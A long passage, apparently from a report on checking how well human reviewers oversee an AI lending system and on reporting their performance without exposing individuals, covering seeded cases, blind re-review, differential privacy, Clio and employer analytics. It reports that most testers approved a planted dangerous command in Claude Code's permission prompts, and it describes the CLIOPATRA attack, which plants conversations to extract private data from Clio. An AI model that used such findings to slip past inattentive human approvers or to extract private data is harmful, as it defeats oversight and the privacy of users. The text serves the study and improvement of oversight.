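Seeding can also change the performance it is supposed to measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and seeded errors make them less rare. Experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found a benefit from scattering known targets through a search task and giving feedback on them. This is a good reason to seed cases, but the catch rate may drop again when the lender stops. The effect is probably modest at the lender, where 5% of recommendations are already wrong and 200 seeded cases would raise the number of errors in a quarter from 900 to 1,100.

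TIP data can show how working conditions affect detection, as well as how individual screeners perform. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study of airport screeners under high workload. Their hit rate began to fall after ten minutes and then declined faster as the shift went on. An airport can use that finding to schedule breaks without knowing which screener missed what.

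The data from the airport that Buser and colleagues studied also have a gap. The system recorded only totals of rejected ordinary bags, and many of those bags contained oversized liquids or laptops that passengers had not unpacked. The researchers therefore could not calculate a false alarm rate, and a screener with a high score may have been observant or may simply have rejected a lot of bags.

### How many seeded cases the lender needs

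Suppose the lender seeds 200 cases in a quarter, eight for each of its 25 reviewers, and they catch 140. The team's catch rate on seeded cases is 70%. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 70% and 200 cases, this gives about 6 percentage points either way.

The formula treats the 200 results as independent, and they may not be. If some reviewers are consistently better than others, eight results from one person tell the lender less about the team than eight results from different people. Statisticians express this as an intra-reviewer correlation, which is zero when results from the same reviewer are no more alike than any others. With a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of

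1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7

and the margin by the square root of that, to about 8 points. The lender can still say with reasonable confidence that its team catches between 62% and 78% of errors like the seeded ones.

For one reviewer, *n* is 8 and the margin of error is about 32 percentage points, so a reviewer who caught five or six cases could be excellent or mediocre. If every reviewer had a true catch rate of 70%, about 6% of them would catch three or fewer of their eight cases by chance, and about 6% would catch all eight. In a team of 25 such reviewers, one or two would score three or lower each quarter, and one or two would get a perfect score. A manager who warned the low scorers and praised the high scorers would mostly be responding to luck.

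Patience does not solve this. At eight cases a quarter, a reviewer would need about three years to reach 100 cases, roughly the number that gave a reliability of 0.7 at the airport, and almost seven years to reach 214. Both the reviewer and the AI system would have changed by then. The lender could instead seed 100 cases per reviewer every quarter, but at 12 minutes each these would take 500 hours, a whole month of the team's review time. (The airport's figures will not transfer exactly, because they depend on how much the people in a team differ.)

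The lender can therefore support a claim about its team without individual scores, and any individual scores it could realistically collect would be too noisy to use. To correct for clustering, it needs to know which results came from the same person, but it can track this with a random code for each person and delete the codes after the calculation.

Even a sample this small can reveal a reviewer who approves everything, because a reviewer with a true catch rate of 70% would miss all eight seeded cases only about once in 15,000 quarters. A lender worried about rubber-stamping could agree in advance to investigate only when a reviewer misses all eight. This would find the reviewer who has stopped reading without ranking the other 24.

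### Blind re-review of real cases

Seeded cases measure how reviewers handle invented errors. In blind re-review, a second person decides a sample of real cases without seeing the AI system's output or the first reviewer's decision. The lender draws files at random, removes the recommendation and the decision, and gives the documents to an experienced colleague who has enough time to review them. It then compares the colleague's decision with the recommendation and the first reviewer's decision, and a third person settles any disagreements.

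The second person has to be blind because a recommendation influences whoever reads it. Ghanem points out that someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) similarly distinguishes a second person who confirms or challenges a colleague's decision from two people who decide in parallel, each unaware of the other's judgement. Deciding in parallel reduces bias from the first judgement.

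Only one recommendation in 20 is wrong, so with a simple random sample the lender would have to re-review about 4,000 files to find 200 errors. At 12 minutes each, that would take 800 hours. The lender can do better by sampling overrides and approvals at different rates. A quarter made up of three months like the one above would have 540 overrides and 17,460 approvals. The lender would re-review all the overrides and 900 randomly chosen approvals, shuffled together so that the second reader cannot tell them apart. This would take 288 hours, about seven times as long as reviewing the seeded cases.

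Suppose 450 of the overrides turn out to be right and 90 wrong, and 24 of the 900 approvals should have been overrides. Scaled up to all approvals, 24 in 900 means about 466 missed errors. The catch rate is then

450/(450 + 466) ≈ 49%

The estimate of missed errors rests on only 24 cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. From the same exercise, the lender can also estimate the AI system's error rate (916 in 18,000, or 5.1%) and the false overrides, neither of which it can get from the seeded cases.

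The reviewers caught 70% of the seeded errors but only about half of the real ones. The override log had already suggested a lower rate for real errors, since it gave an upper limit of 60%. A lender that used its seeded cases to tell a regulator "our reviewers catch 70% of errors" would be overstating the rate, probably in good faith.

Ghanem, writing about software security, proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the machine's own errors by the miss rate on independently seeded ones. For the lender this is 51% divided by 30%, or 1.7. Ghanem takes a ratio above one as a sign that the checker tends to fail on the same cases as the machine. An unclear payslip, for instance, can mislead both the software and the reviewer. A high ratio could also mean that the seeded cases were too easy. In either case, the remedy is to base next quarter's seeded cases on the errors that blind re-review has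 uncovered, with the applicants' details changed.

The method depends heavily on the second readers' accuracy. If they wrongly disagreed with just 2% of the sound approvals, they would flag about 18 of them as errors, on top of the 24 real errors, and the lender would think its reviewers far worse than they are. A third person therefore has to check every disagreement. When the first reviewer, the second reader and the AI system all make the same mistake, nobody finds it. Later repayments are only a partial check, because applicants the lender refused never get the chance to repay.

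Blind re-review needs little deception, since reviewers can know that the lender samples closed files. It gives another employee access to applicants' financial records, so the lender should remove names and addresses where it can. Applicants in the sample may benefit if the lender corrects the wrong decisions it finds. The EDPS stresses that sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect, when the harm may already have occurred, and that people outside the sample get no second review. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The lender would then have to weight the results so that its estimate applies to all files, not just the difficult ones.

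Independent judgement could also replace the usual form of review. *Beyond AI advice* compares ordinary AI advice with an arrangement in which a person and an AI system decide separately and a second person breaks the tie when they disagree. The lender's reviewers do not have time to decide every file this way, so for now they can make blind decisions only on a sample.

### Studies with recruited participants

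In a controlled study, participants agree to review prepared cases whose right answers the researchers know. The researchers can randomly assign participants to different conditions, such as two layouts of the reviewer's screen, and compare how many errors each group catches and how many correct decisions it overrides. The reviews don't affect any real applicants. Researchers often hide which behaviour they are measuring, but participants know they are in a study.

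A useful comparison needs many participants. To test whether a new layout raises the catch rate from 70% to 80%, the lender's software provider would need about 82 people for each layout. This assumes the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, five wrong files per person and an intra-reviewer correlation of 0.1. If each of the 164 participants reads 20 files at 12 minutes a file, the study takes 656 hours. A study this large makes more sense for a provider with many customers than for a single lender. Langer and colleagues add in their paper on compliance testing that reliable conclusions often require several studies.

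Five errors in 20 files is also five times the rate the lender's reviewers see in live work, and that alone can make them seem better at catching errors than they are. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment that measured this difference. Over nine months, researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a test session, where half the cases were positive. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% in the test session. A controlled study is therefore better for comparing two designs than for predicting how many errors a department will catch in live work.

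### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The Joint Research Centre's experiment with recruitment and lending professionals is among the largest studies of this type. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan, tripled it, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how each "employee" and "borrower" had behaved, which a real lender never knows about the people it refuses.

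They used this data to train AI systems that recommended applicants. The "generic" version took gender and nationality into account, and the "fair" version did not. Then 1,411 professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with one of the two systems. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told participants which system they had and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

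Even when a system graded one applicant clearly above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following either system throughout. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed reluctance to use the algorithm rather than automation bias. This is a reason not to assume that reviewers always err by accepting too much.

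The systems still influenced whom participants chose. Without AI, participants favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system they discriminated against women. Human oversight did not filter out the bias, although the participants knew about it. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

The study cannot show how often the lender's reviewers would catch errors. Participants compared short profiles and had no documents to check, so they could not have found a misread payslip. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of them saw the experiment's relevance to real situations but criticised the choice of applicant characteristics and the format of the recommendations. The result also depends on the study's standard of fairness. The fair system still used age, so a participant who overrode it for marking down older applicants would have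 been rejecting "fair" advice.

Participants also complained that at work they rarely learn whether their decisions were right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a short statement of the findings, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The lender could do this by showing a reviewer the error in each seeded case straight after the decision, as airports do, and showing it to nobody else. A reviewer who missed the payslip error would learn from it without the manager getting a score based on eight cases.

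### The Claude Code figures

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of the programming agent approved 97% of its permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

The same people can evidently say no, and Anthropic suspects that many click through individual prompts by reflex. The two figures do not prove this, because a plan gives a user much more to disagree with, including matters of taste, while most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The 97% also leaves out prompts that users had switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

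Anthropic ran a test in which the correct response was known. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

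With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about 2 points, so the setting is a bigger concern than chance. Testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, and may reasonably have assumed that nothing there could do damage. Unless the dangerous command appeared at a random position, the drop after 50 prompts may also partly reflect which testers got that far, since the fastest clickers see the most prompts. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the figures to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, and poor human performance strengthens that case.

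Even so, such a low catch rate for an obvious danger is hard to explain away entirely. The decline over a session also fits what Yu and colleagues found among code reviewers, who approved more as they gained experience. The lender's reviewers have one advantage over the testers, because checking files is their job rather than an interruption to it, but they may still tire.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study produced a precise figure for the group but almost no information about any one person. It could still show when in a session people stopped paying attention. The lender can do the same by spreading its seeded cases at random over the working day and comparing early cases with late ones instead of comparing reviewers. With 100 cases in the first half of shifts and 100 in the second, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 percentage points, so one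 quarter's results would reveal a steep decline but not a gentle one.

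## Reporting on groups without exposing individuals

A catch rate of 70% for 25 reviewers is an aggregate-only metric, meaning the lender reports it for the group and never for one person. Even without names, it can still expose someone, depending on who reads it and what else that reader knows. The lender therefore has to decide who it is protecting the reviewers from before it chooses a technique.

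### Who reads the report

A reviewer's identity is hardest to hide from their line manager, who knows who was on holiday in August, who handles self-employed applicants and who joined last month. The manager also decides on the reviewer's appraisal. The employer's IT and personnel departments know the reviewers less well but can usually access the raw logs. A software vendor may store those logs without knowing anyone in them, and a regulator normally sees only what the lender sends.

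The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has drafted guidelines on when data counts as anonymous. The draft was open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. For example, a team average could be anonymous for the regulator but personal data for the lender, which still holds the individual results. A vendor that works on the lender's instructions is in the same legal position as the lender, so sending it the logs does not make them anonymous.

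### Recording less

The surest way to protect an individual result is not to record it. When a reviewer finishes a seeded case, the software could add one to a count of seeded cases and, if the reviewer corrected the error, one to a count of errors caught. At the end of the quarter the counts might be 200 and 140, and no manager, hacker or court could work out an individual's score from them.

This works only if no other record shows who handled the seeded files. Anyone with the software's log and a list of those files could look that up, so the software has to remove their log entries when it withdraws them. It should also hide the counts until the quarter ends, or a manager could work out a reviewer's result by comparing the counts before and after that reviewer's case. The lender also loses information. With only two totals, it cannot tell whether one reviewer missed all eight cases, and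 it cannot correct its margin of error for differences between reviewers.

Early deletion keeps those options open for a while. The lender stores each reviewer's results until it has calculated the quarterly figures, then destroys them. The EDPB counts immediate anonymisation and deletion in favour of an employer that relies on its legitimate interests. Until deletion, the reviewers have no more protection than if the lender kept everything, and copies in backups or exported spreadsheets will survive it. The lender also cannot recalculate a figure later found to be wrong, so it should check the calculation before it deletes the data.

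While the lender keeps the results, it can store them under pseudonyms, such as a random code for each reviewer. A reader without the list linking codes to names cannot see directly whose results they are. Some systems instead calculate each code from the staff number with a hash function, a formula that is impractical to run backwards. But anyone who knows the formula and the 25 staff numbers can calculate all 25 codes and match them to the stored ones. The EDPB does not accept easily reversed pseudonyms as anonymous.

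Even random codes fail to hide identities if the rest of the record is distinctive. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2023 draft, finalised in 2025) describes how Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in medical records without names. In 1997 she matched gender, postal code and date of birth against the public voter register, and found that the combination was unique for 87% of Americans. At the lender, a manager could use the holiday calendar in the same way. If the log lists 240 files a month under each code, and one code has no files between 3 and 14 August, the manager knows whose code it is and can read the rest of that person's year. Changing the codes every month limits what the manager can read to that month.

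### Minimum group sizes and subtraction

Most reporting software protects people with a minimum group size, displaying a figure only if it covers enough people, say ten. The rule is easy to explain and check, but it applies to each figure separately, so readers can sometimes work out a hidden figure from two displayed ones.

Last month the lender's 25 reviewers overrode 180 of 6,000 recommendations. Suppose the team has one trainee, and the manager filters out trainees. The dashboard now shows that 24 reviewers overrode 178 of 5,760 recommendations. Both groups are far above the minimum size, but the manager can subtract one report from the other and learn that the trainee overrode 2 of 240 recommendations. This is a differencing attack, and it takes no technical skill.

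Rounding the percentages gives limited protection. If the two reports gave override rates of 3.0% and 3.1%, the manager could still work out that the trainee overrode between 0 and 6 recommendations, below the average of about 7. In a similar example from the EDPB, a company pays its six engineers €550,000 in total, and an internal report puts the cost of a team containing five of them at €480,000. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

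Software can also hide a small number but show enough other figures for readers to work it out. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining one must be high. A group result also reveals each person's result when everyone's is the same. If ten reviewers together catch none of their 80 seeded cases, the manager knows that each reviewer caught none, however large the minimum group size.

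The lender can prevent most of this by fixing the groups in advance and switching off the filters. With a minimum of ten reviewers per group, 25 reviewers make at most two groups, and the lender should not publish any other grouping that overlaps with them. The software should also allocate eight seeded cases to each reviewer, because a manager who could send nearly all of them to one reviewer would get that reviewer's score labelled as a 25-person average.

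### Randomised response

Only the reviewers can answer some questions about oversight. Suppose the lender wants to know how many of them approved at least one file last month without reading the payslip. Few would admit it, even in a survey that promised anonymity. Survey researchers have used randomised response for such questions since the 1960s. Each reviewer tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads or "no" for tails.

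A reviewer who did it will say yes three times in four, and one who did not will say yes once in four. A yes is therefore weak evidence against any one person. But the lender knows how the coins behave and can correct for them. If *y* is the share of yes answers, the estimated share of reviewers who did it is

2*y* − ½

If 10 of 25 reviewers answer yes, *y* is 40% and the estimate is 30%. The method protects reviewers even from whoever collects the answers, which a minimum group size cannot do.

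This protection makes the estimate less accurate. For 25 people the margin of error is about 39 percentage points, so an estimate of 30% could mean anything from almost nobody to two thirds of the team having done it. To get the margin down to 5 points, the lender would need about 1,500 reviewers. Repeating the survey every month would make the average more accurate but gradually remove the protection, because after a year a reviewer who always approves some files unread will have said yes about nine times, and one who never does about three times.

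### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published result would have been about as likely without any one person's data. NIST's definition compares two sets of data, *D*₁ and *D*₂, that differ only in what one individual contributed. A method *M* for producing results has the guarantee if, for every possible set of outcomes *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

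The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 1, changing all of one reviewer's data can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. NIST considers values up to 1 strong protection in most cases. Many organisations have used values up to 20, which do not always protect people meaningfully. One round of the coin survey has an ε of about 1.1, because a reviewer whose true answer is yes is three times as likely to report yes as one whose true answer is no.

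Software usually achieves the guarantee by adding random noise to a figure before anyone sees it. How much noise it needs depends on how far one person can move the figure. If the lender's team rate is the plain average of *n* individual rates, one reviewer who goes from catching nothing to catching everything moves it by 1/*n*. With the most common type of noise, called Laplace noise, the standard deviation is then

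√2/(*n*ε)

At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points for 25 reviewers and 0.57 for 250. The lender's margin of error on its 70% catch rate was already about 8 points, and the noise widens it to about 14. For a bank with 250 reviewers and the same eight seeded cases each, the noise would widen the margin only from 2.6 to 2.8 points.

The noise prevents a manager from working out one reviewer's catch rate by subtraction. If the manager gets a noisy rate for all 25 reviewers and another for 24 of them, the rate calculated for the missing reviewer has a standard deviation of 200 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

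Noise with a standard deviation of 5.7 points would obscure an override rate of 3%. To reduce the noise, the lender could count at most 24 overrides per reviewer each month, a tenth of the reviewer's files. One person could then move the team's rate by only 0.4 points, and the standard deviation would fall to 0.57 points. However, the report would undercount overrides whenever a reviewer made more than 24 in a month.

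### Repeated reports and what ε covers

Every release weakens the protection, because a reader can average out the noise over many reports. The ε values add up, so NIST describes the total as a privacy budget. Twelve monthly catch rates at ε = 1 add up to 12, which raises the factor of 2.7 to about 160,000. To keep the total for the year at or below 1, the lender has to add more noise to each report.

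| Reports a year | ε for each report | Noise for 25 reviewers | Noise for 250 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.7 points | 0.57 points |
| 4 | 0.25 | 23 points | 2.3 points |
| 12 | 0.083 | 68 points | 6.8 points |

The lender can issue one such report a year, but monthly reports would be useless. It could combine the quarterly results into an annual figure for people outside the company and share the quarterly results with only a very small group.

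A vendor may offer much better accuracy at the same ε by protecting less. The calculations above assume that everything about a reviewer is protected. Under event-level privacy, the two datasets differ in only one event, such as the result of one seeded case. One case out of 200 changes the team's rate by half a point, so noise of 0.7 points is enough. But this hides only whether a reviewer missed a particular payslip. A reviewer who missed all eight differs from one who caught all eight in eight events, so the limit on how much more likely an outcome can become rises from a factor of 2.7 to about 3,000. NIST gives the example of taxi data, where event-level privacy can hide a single trip but not where the passenger lives.

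A reviewer's pattern of decisions usually matters more than any single decision, because few people lose their jobs over one file, so a guarantee that covers only single decisions may not protect them. Resetting the guarantee every month has a similar weakness because, as NIST notes, it does not protect behaviour that recurs every month. A lender that reads "ε = 1" in a brochure should ask whether it covers one decision, one month or one worker.

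Adding noise to the report also doesn't protect the records behind it. NIST warns that a breach of the raw data cancels the guarantee completely. An old dashboard that still displays the exact total does the same. *Models Matter* criticises the usual explanations of differential privacy because the privacy people can expect depends on where the noise is added. If each reviewer's computer adds it before sending anything, as in the coin survey, the employer never receives the true value, but if a central server adds it, the reviewers have to trust whoever runs the server.

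### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a server calculate an exact total without receiving the individual values. Suppose reviewers A, B and C caught 6, 3 and 7 seeded cases. Their computers count from 0 to 99 and then start again at 0, so 101 becomes 1 and −98 becomes 2. Each pair of computers agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its result and the other subtracts. Say A and B agree on 41, A and C on 17, and B and C on 88.

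- A sends 6 + 41 + 17 = 64
- B sends 3 − 41 + 88 = 50
- C sends 7 − 17 − 88 = −98, which becomes 2

The server adds 64, 50 and 2 to get 116, which becomes 16. The three messages look random by themselves, but 16 is the true total because the secret numbers cancel out. The server can learn an individual result only with help. For example, if B and C both told it their results, it could subtract them from 16 to get A's.

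If one computer goes offline partway through, its secret numbers do not cancel and the total is meaningless, so practical systems need a recovery procedure. The server also cannot detect false results. Because the total is exact, subtracting a 24-person total from a 25-person one still reveals the remaining person's result, unless the computers also add noise.

The lender's review software already records each decision centrally, so encrypting the results afterwards would hide nothing from the employer. The method suits organisations that do not want to show one another their figures. Ten lenders that use the same credit model could let its provider calculate their combined catch rate without learning which lender's reviewers did worst.

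### What an average hides

The better these techniques work, the harder it is for the lender to see a problem confined to a few people. A catch rate of 70% could mean that all 25 reviewers catch about 70% of errors, or that 20 of them catch 84% and the other five catch 14%.

If those rates held for the 300 real errors in a month, the five weak reviewers would receive 60 and miss about 52, while the other 20 reviewers would receive 240 and miss about 38. A fifth of the team would account for more than half of the missed errors, and an applicant's chance of having an error caught would depend heavily on which reviewer received the file.

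One remedy is to publish a measure of spread next to the average, such as the number of reviewers who caught three or fewer of their eight seeded cases. In an even team, chance alone would put one or two people in that group, but the split team would have about five. One person can change this count by only one, so at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, and the lender could usually tell the two teams apart. But the count uses as much of the privacy budget as the average did, and publishing that five people did badly also encourages the manager to guess who they are.

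Dividing the results by working conditions is often more useful. If the weak results cluster in files from self-employed applicants or in the last two hours of a shift, the lender can change the training or the rota without knowing any names. This reveals little about individuals as long as everyone handles some of each type. If the same five people always work the late shift, the late-shift figure covers only them.

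The agreed check on anyone who misses all eight cases would also help, provided that the manager sees no other individual results. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 14% would miss all eight in about 30% of quarters, so the check would identify at least one of the five in roughly five quarters out of six. It protects privacy less than the other remedies, because somebody has to hold identifiable results until the quarter ends. For a lender with 25 reviewers it still seems the best compromise, since it exposes almost nobody who is doing the job.

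### Clio

Anthropic's Clio applies minimum group sizes to text. It analyses how people use the company's AI model, Claude, without anyone reading their conversations. Claude summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. Claude describes each remaining group, and a model then removes any descriptions that still contain private information.

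*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains that formal guarantees such as differential privacy are difficult to apply to rich text, so the tool relies on several imperfect layers of privacy protection. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups design studies with it, each covering about 250,000 conversations. According to the pilot's appendix, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. They did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

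The Imperial team worked from the published results, while *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) considered an attacker who can also add conversations to the data. It tested the attack on a local copy of Clio, using public conversations mixed with invented medical ones. Knowing only a patient's age, gender and one symptom, the attacker could extract the medical history in up to 65% of cases, depending on the AI model. With Claude models and 100,000 conversations, the share fell to 2%, even though the attacker knew five symptoms.

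Anthropic thinks such an attack would take far more effort than it is worth, because an outsider would not know when to plant the conversations and random sampling would leave most of them out. Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers and their acquaintances would know more than a stranger. The danger to any one Claude user is probably small. But most of the obstacles disappear in a team of 25 whose manager assigns the work, so the lender cannot take Clio's record as evidence that a minimum group size will be enough.

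Clio also shows that this kind of privacy can make results less accurate. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that this is hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on a public dataset, but some that worked there failed on real conversations. A lender that deletes individual results should likewise test its calculation on invented data first, and expect the test to catch only some mistakes.

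### Names removed and names hidden

In 2020 Microsoft offered employers a tool called Productivity Score, which measured how their staff used its office software. A preview version showed each employee's name and activity over 28 days. Wolfie Christl, a privacy researcher, pointed out that managers could see the number of days an employee had sent emails or used the chat, as reported in ITPro's *Microsoft anonymises Productivity Score feature after privacy backlash*.

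Within about a week, Microsoft (2020) removed the names and limited five of the measures, including communication and meetings, to totals for the whole organisation. Three technical measures kept device identifiers so that IT staff could fix faults. An IT department generally knows who has which laptop, so these identifiers are only pseudonyms. But those measures concern matters such as network connections, and employers could no longer see the most intrusive figures. Microsoft gave up little by making the change, because a company can find out whether its staff have adopted a program without knowing who has not.

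Anthropic designed its smart reports differently. It made them generally available to business customers in October 2026. An administrator picks a team and a period of up to 28 days. Claude reads a sample of the team's conversations and reports what kinds of work people did, what it cost and where they got stuck. The report's reader can open a type of work to see individual sessions, each with a date and a one-paragraph summary.

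According to Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports*, the reports are off by default and show "User" in place of a name. An owner of the company's account can allow readers to reveal names, and the software logs each reveal. Some protections cannot be turned off, so nobody can ask the report about health, union activity or political views, and it doesn't summarise sessions that Claude recognises as touching on those topics. Anthropic also says employers should not use the reports to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions.

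The ÖGB, Austria's trade union federation, objected within days. In *Künstliche Intelligenz darf unterstützen, aber nicht ausspionieren* (2026), its digital expert Sebastian Klocker warned that employers could use such tools to monitor and rate their staff, and argued that an assurance to the contrary is a reason to look closely. The federation wants a ban on using AI for permanent monitoring of performance and behaviour. It also wants employers to involve works councils before introducing such a system, and to tell employees what data is analysed and why.

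Klocker's objection is fair even if every employer leaves the names hidden. Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) says that owners can let team leads run reports on their own groups, and a team lead who reads a summary of work on a particular customer's contract will often know who did it. The instructions give no minimum team size. Anthropic's *View usage analytics for Team and Enterprise plans* also lists statistics that name people, including a spending report with each user's email address and a leaderboard of programmers. An administrator who can see both these statistics and the group reports could sometimes match an expensive session to the person with the highest bill.

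Anthropic's default settings are more protective than those of Microsoft's preview, and logging the reveals also records who looked. But the log will deter a curious manager only if someone outside management reads it.

### A promise not to look

When an owner has left the setting off, a team lead cannot use the software to reveal a name. The owner can change the setting, so protection from the employer is only a promise. Anthropic's statement about employment decisions is also a rule about what employers should do with information they are able to obtain.

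The EDPB says that an organisation assessing whether data is anonymous may generally assume that people obey the law, but should give less weight to such promises in a contract. A contract can support technical measures, but the parties can change or ignore it. The board also says organisations should not call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if somebody can still identify the people in it.

A promise not to look at individual scores can still be useful, particularly if breaking it leaves a record and has consequences. It is weakest when the employer most wants to look, such as after a costly mistake or before a round of redundancies. To keep its promise, a lender will then have to resist its own managers, and possibly a court order, unless it has already deleted the scores and has nothing to hand over.

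The lender may have to show who decided a disputed loan, so it cannot delete everything. In the records it keeps for this purpose, it can seal the reviewer's identity so that no one person can open it. Seeded-case results aren't needed for anything like this, so the lender can delete the codes once it has calculated the quarter's figures and followed up with anyone who missed all eight cases. It should tell reviewers that their scores can be looked up until the deletion date, and after that it can tell them that nobody can look them up.

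## Keeping case records that outsiders can check

If a refused applicant believes the lender misread a payslip, a team catch rate of 70% doesn't settle the complaint, because it doesn't show whether reviewers missed an error in this case. Incident investigators also need records of individual cases. If the AI system starts misreading payslips from one employer, they have to find the affected files and establish which version of the software was running. The lender occasionally has to trace a run of bad decisions to the person who made them, because a team average can hide weak reviewers.

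All of this requires case records, which are files that each show how the lender reached one decision, including the AI output and the human's action.

### What the record has to contain

Six items are enough for most disputes. The table fills them in for an applicant who earns €3,100 a month.

| Item | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Input | The payslip and other documents, as they stood on the day |
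| AI output | "Refuse", based on a monthly salary of €1,300 |
| System version | The model and settings in use |
| Human action | The reviewer confirmed the refusal |
| Reason | "Income too low for the repayments" |
| Time | The review ended before the refusal letter went out |

Anyone who reads this record can see that the software swapped two digits and that the reviewer repeated the mistake. The lender can correct the decision without finding out who the reviewer was.

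*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) lists similar contents for records of human decisions about AI agents, but adds the approver's identity, their authority and the information they had. It is right to include the authority and information, which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal would probably have wanted from Uber. A code can replace the approver's identity.

The information on the screen is easy to lose. Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, many organisations could show that the override happened, but far fewer could show what the clinician saw or whether there was still time to intervene. One reply points out that the system has to capture these details at the time of the decision. The lender can do this without recording anyone's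 screen by having its software log which documents and figures it displays.

Another reply proposes a fuller account of each decision, covering the question, the reviewer's intention, the limits of their authority and the alternatives they considered. If this took two minutes a file, the lender's reviewers would spend 200 of their 500 hours a month writing. It is a better use of their time to write one sentence giving the reason for most decisions, and a longer account only for unusual files.

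### Proof drills

A lender with a good policy on case records may still be unable to find the record of a particular case. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes that organisations practise with proof drills, in which staff from several departments rebuild one recent case from its records against a deadline. Their packet has to show what happened and when, which model and settings were in use, where the important inputs came from, who was responsible for review, and what checks took place. An independent reader should be able to follow it from beginning to end.

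Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting deadline for producing the packet in some workflows, adjusted for risk. Regulators could run the same drill by asking for one case instead of auditing a whole system. An organisation that cannot produce the packet has not necessarily done anything wrong, but it should fix the problem and repeat the drill.

The exercise takes little effort, and no one can pass it with an ethics statement. The lender should let an outsider choose the case, since a team that chooses its own is likely to pick one with tidy records.

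The proposal doesn't address the reviewer's privacy. Bouzoukas recommends redaction or controlled access for sensitive data in general, but the packet is supposed to show who reviewed the case. In a monthly drill, colleagues from several departments would examine one reviewer's decision far more closely than any of the other 5,999. The lender can identify the reviewer in the packet by a code, their role and the date of their last training, because the drill tests whether the lender can reconstruct a decision, which doesn't require a name.

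### Can applicants find out who looked at their file?

The EU Court of Justice considered a related request in *Pankki S* (2023). J.M., an employee and customer of a Finnish bank, learned in 2014 that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times in late 2013. In 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had looked, on what dates and why.

The bank explained that J.M. had advised a customer who was owed money by somebody with J.M.'s surname. It had checked whether J.M. was the debtor, which would have been a conflict of interest, and found no conflict. It refused to name the employees who had opened his data.

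The Court held that Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people access to their data, entitled him to the dates and purposes. A person can obtain the names of employees who acted under the organisation's authority and on its instructions only if the names are essential for exercising that person's rights effectively, and the employees' rights must also be considered. An organisation cannot withhold everything just because a log mentions its staff, and should look for a way to share the data without infringing their rights. Someone who still doubts the explanation can complain to the data protection authority, which can demand any information it needs.

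The Court added that the organisation's being a bank made no difference. The hypothetical lender could therefore normally answer an access request with the dates, the purposes and the applicant's own data, and leave out the reviewer's name. But it must be able to find the name if the authority asks for it. The judgment also does not guarantee reviewers anonymity, and a court hearing a dispute about the loan may have separate powers to call the reviewer as a witness.

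### How airlines seal pilots' names

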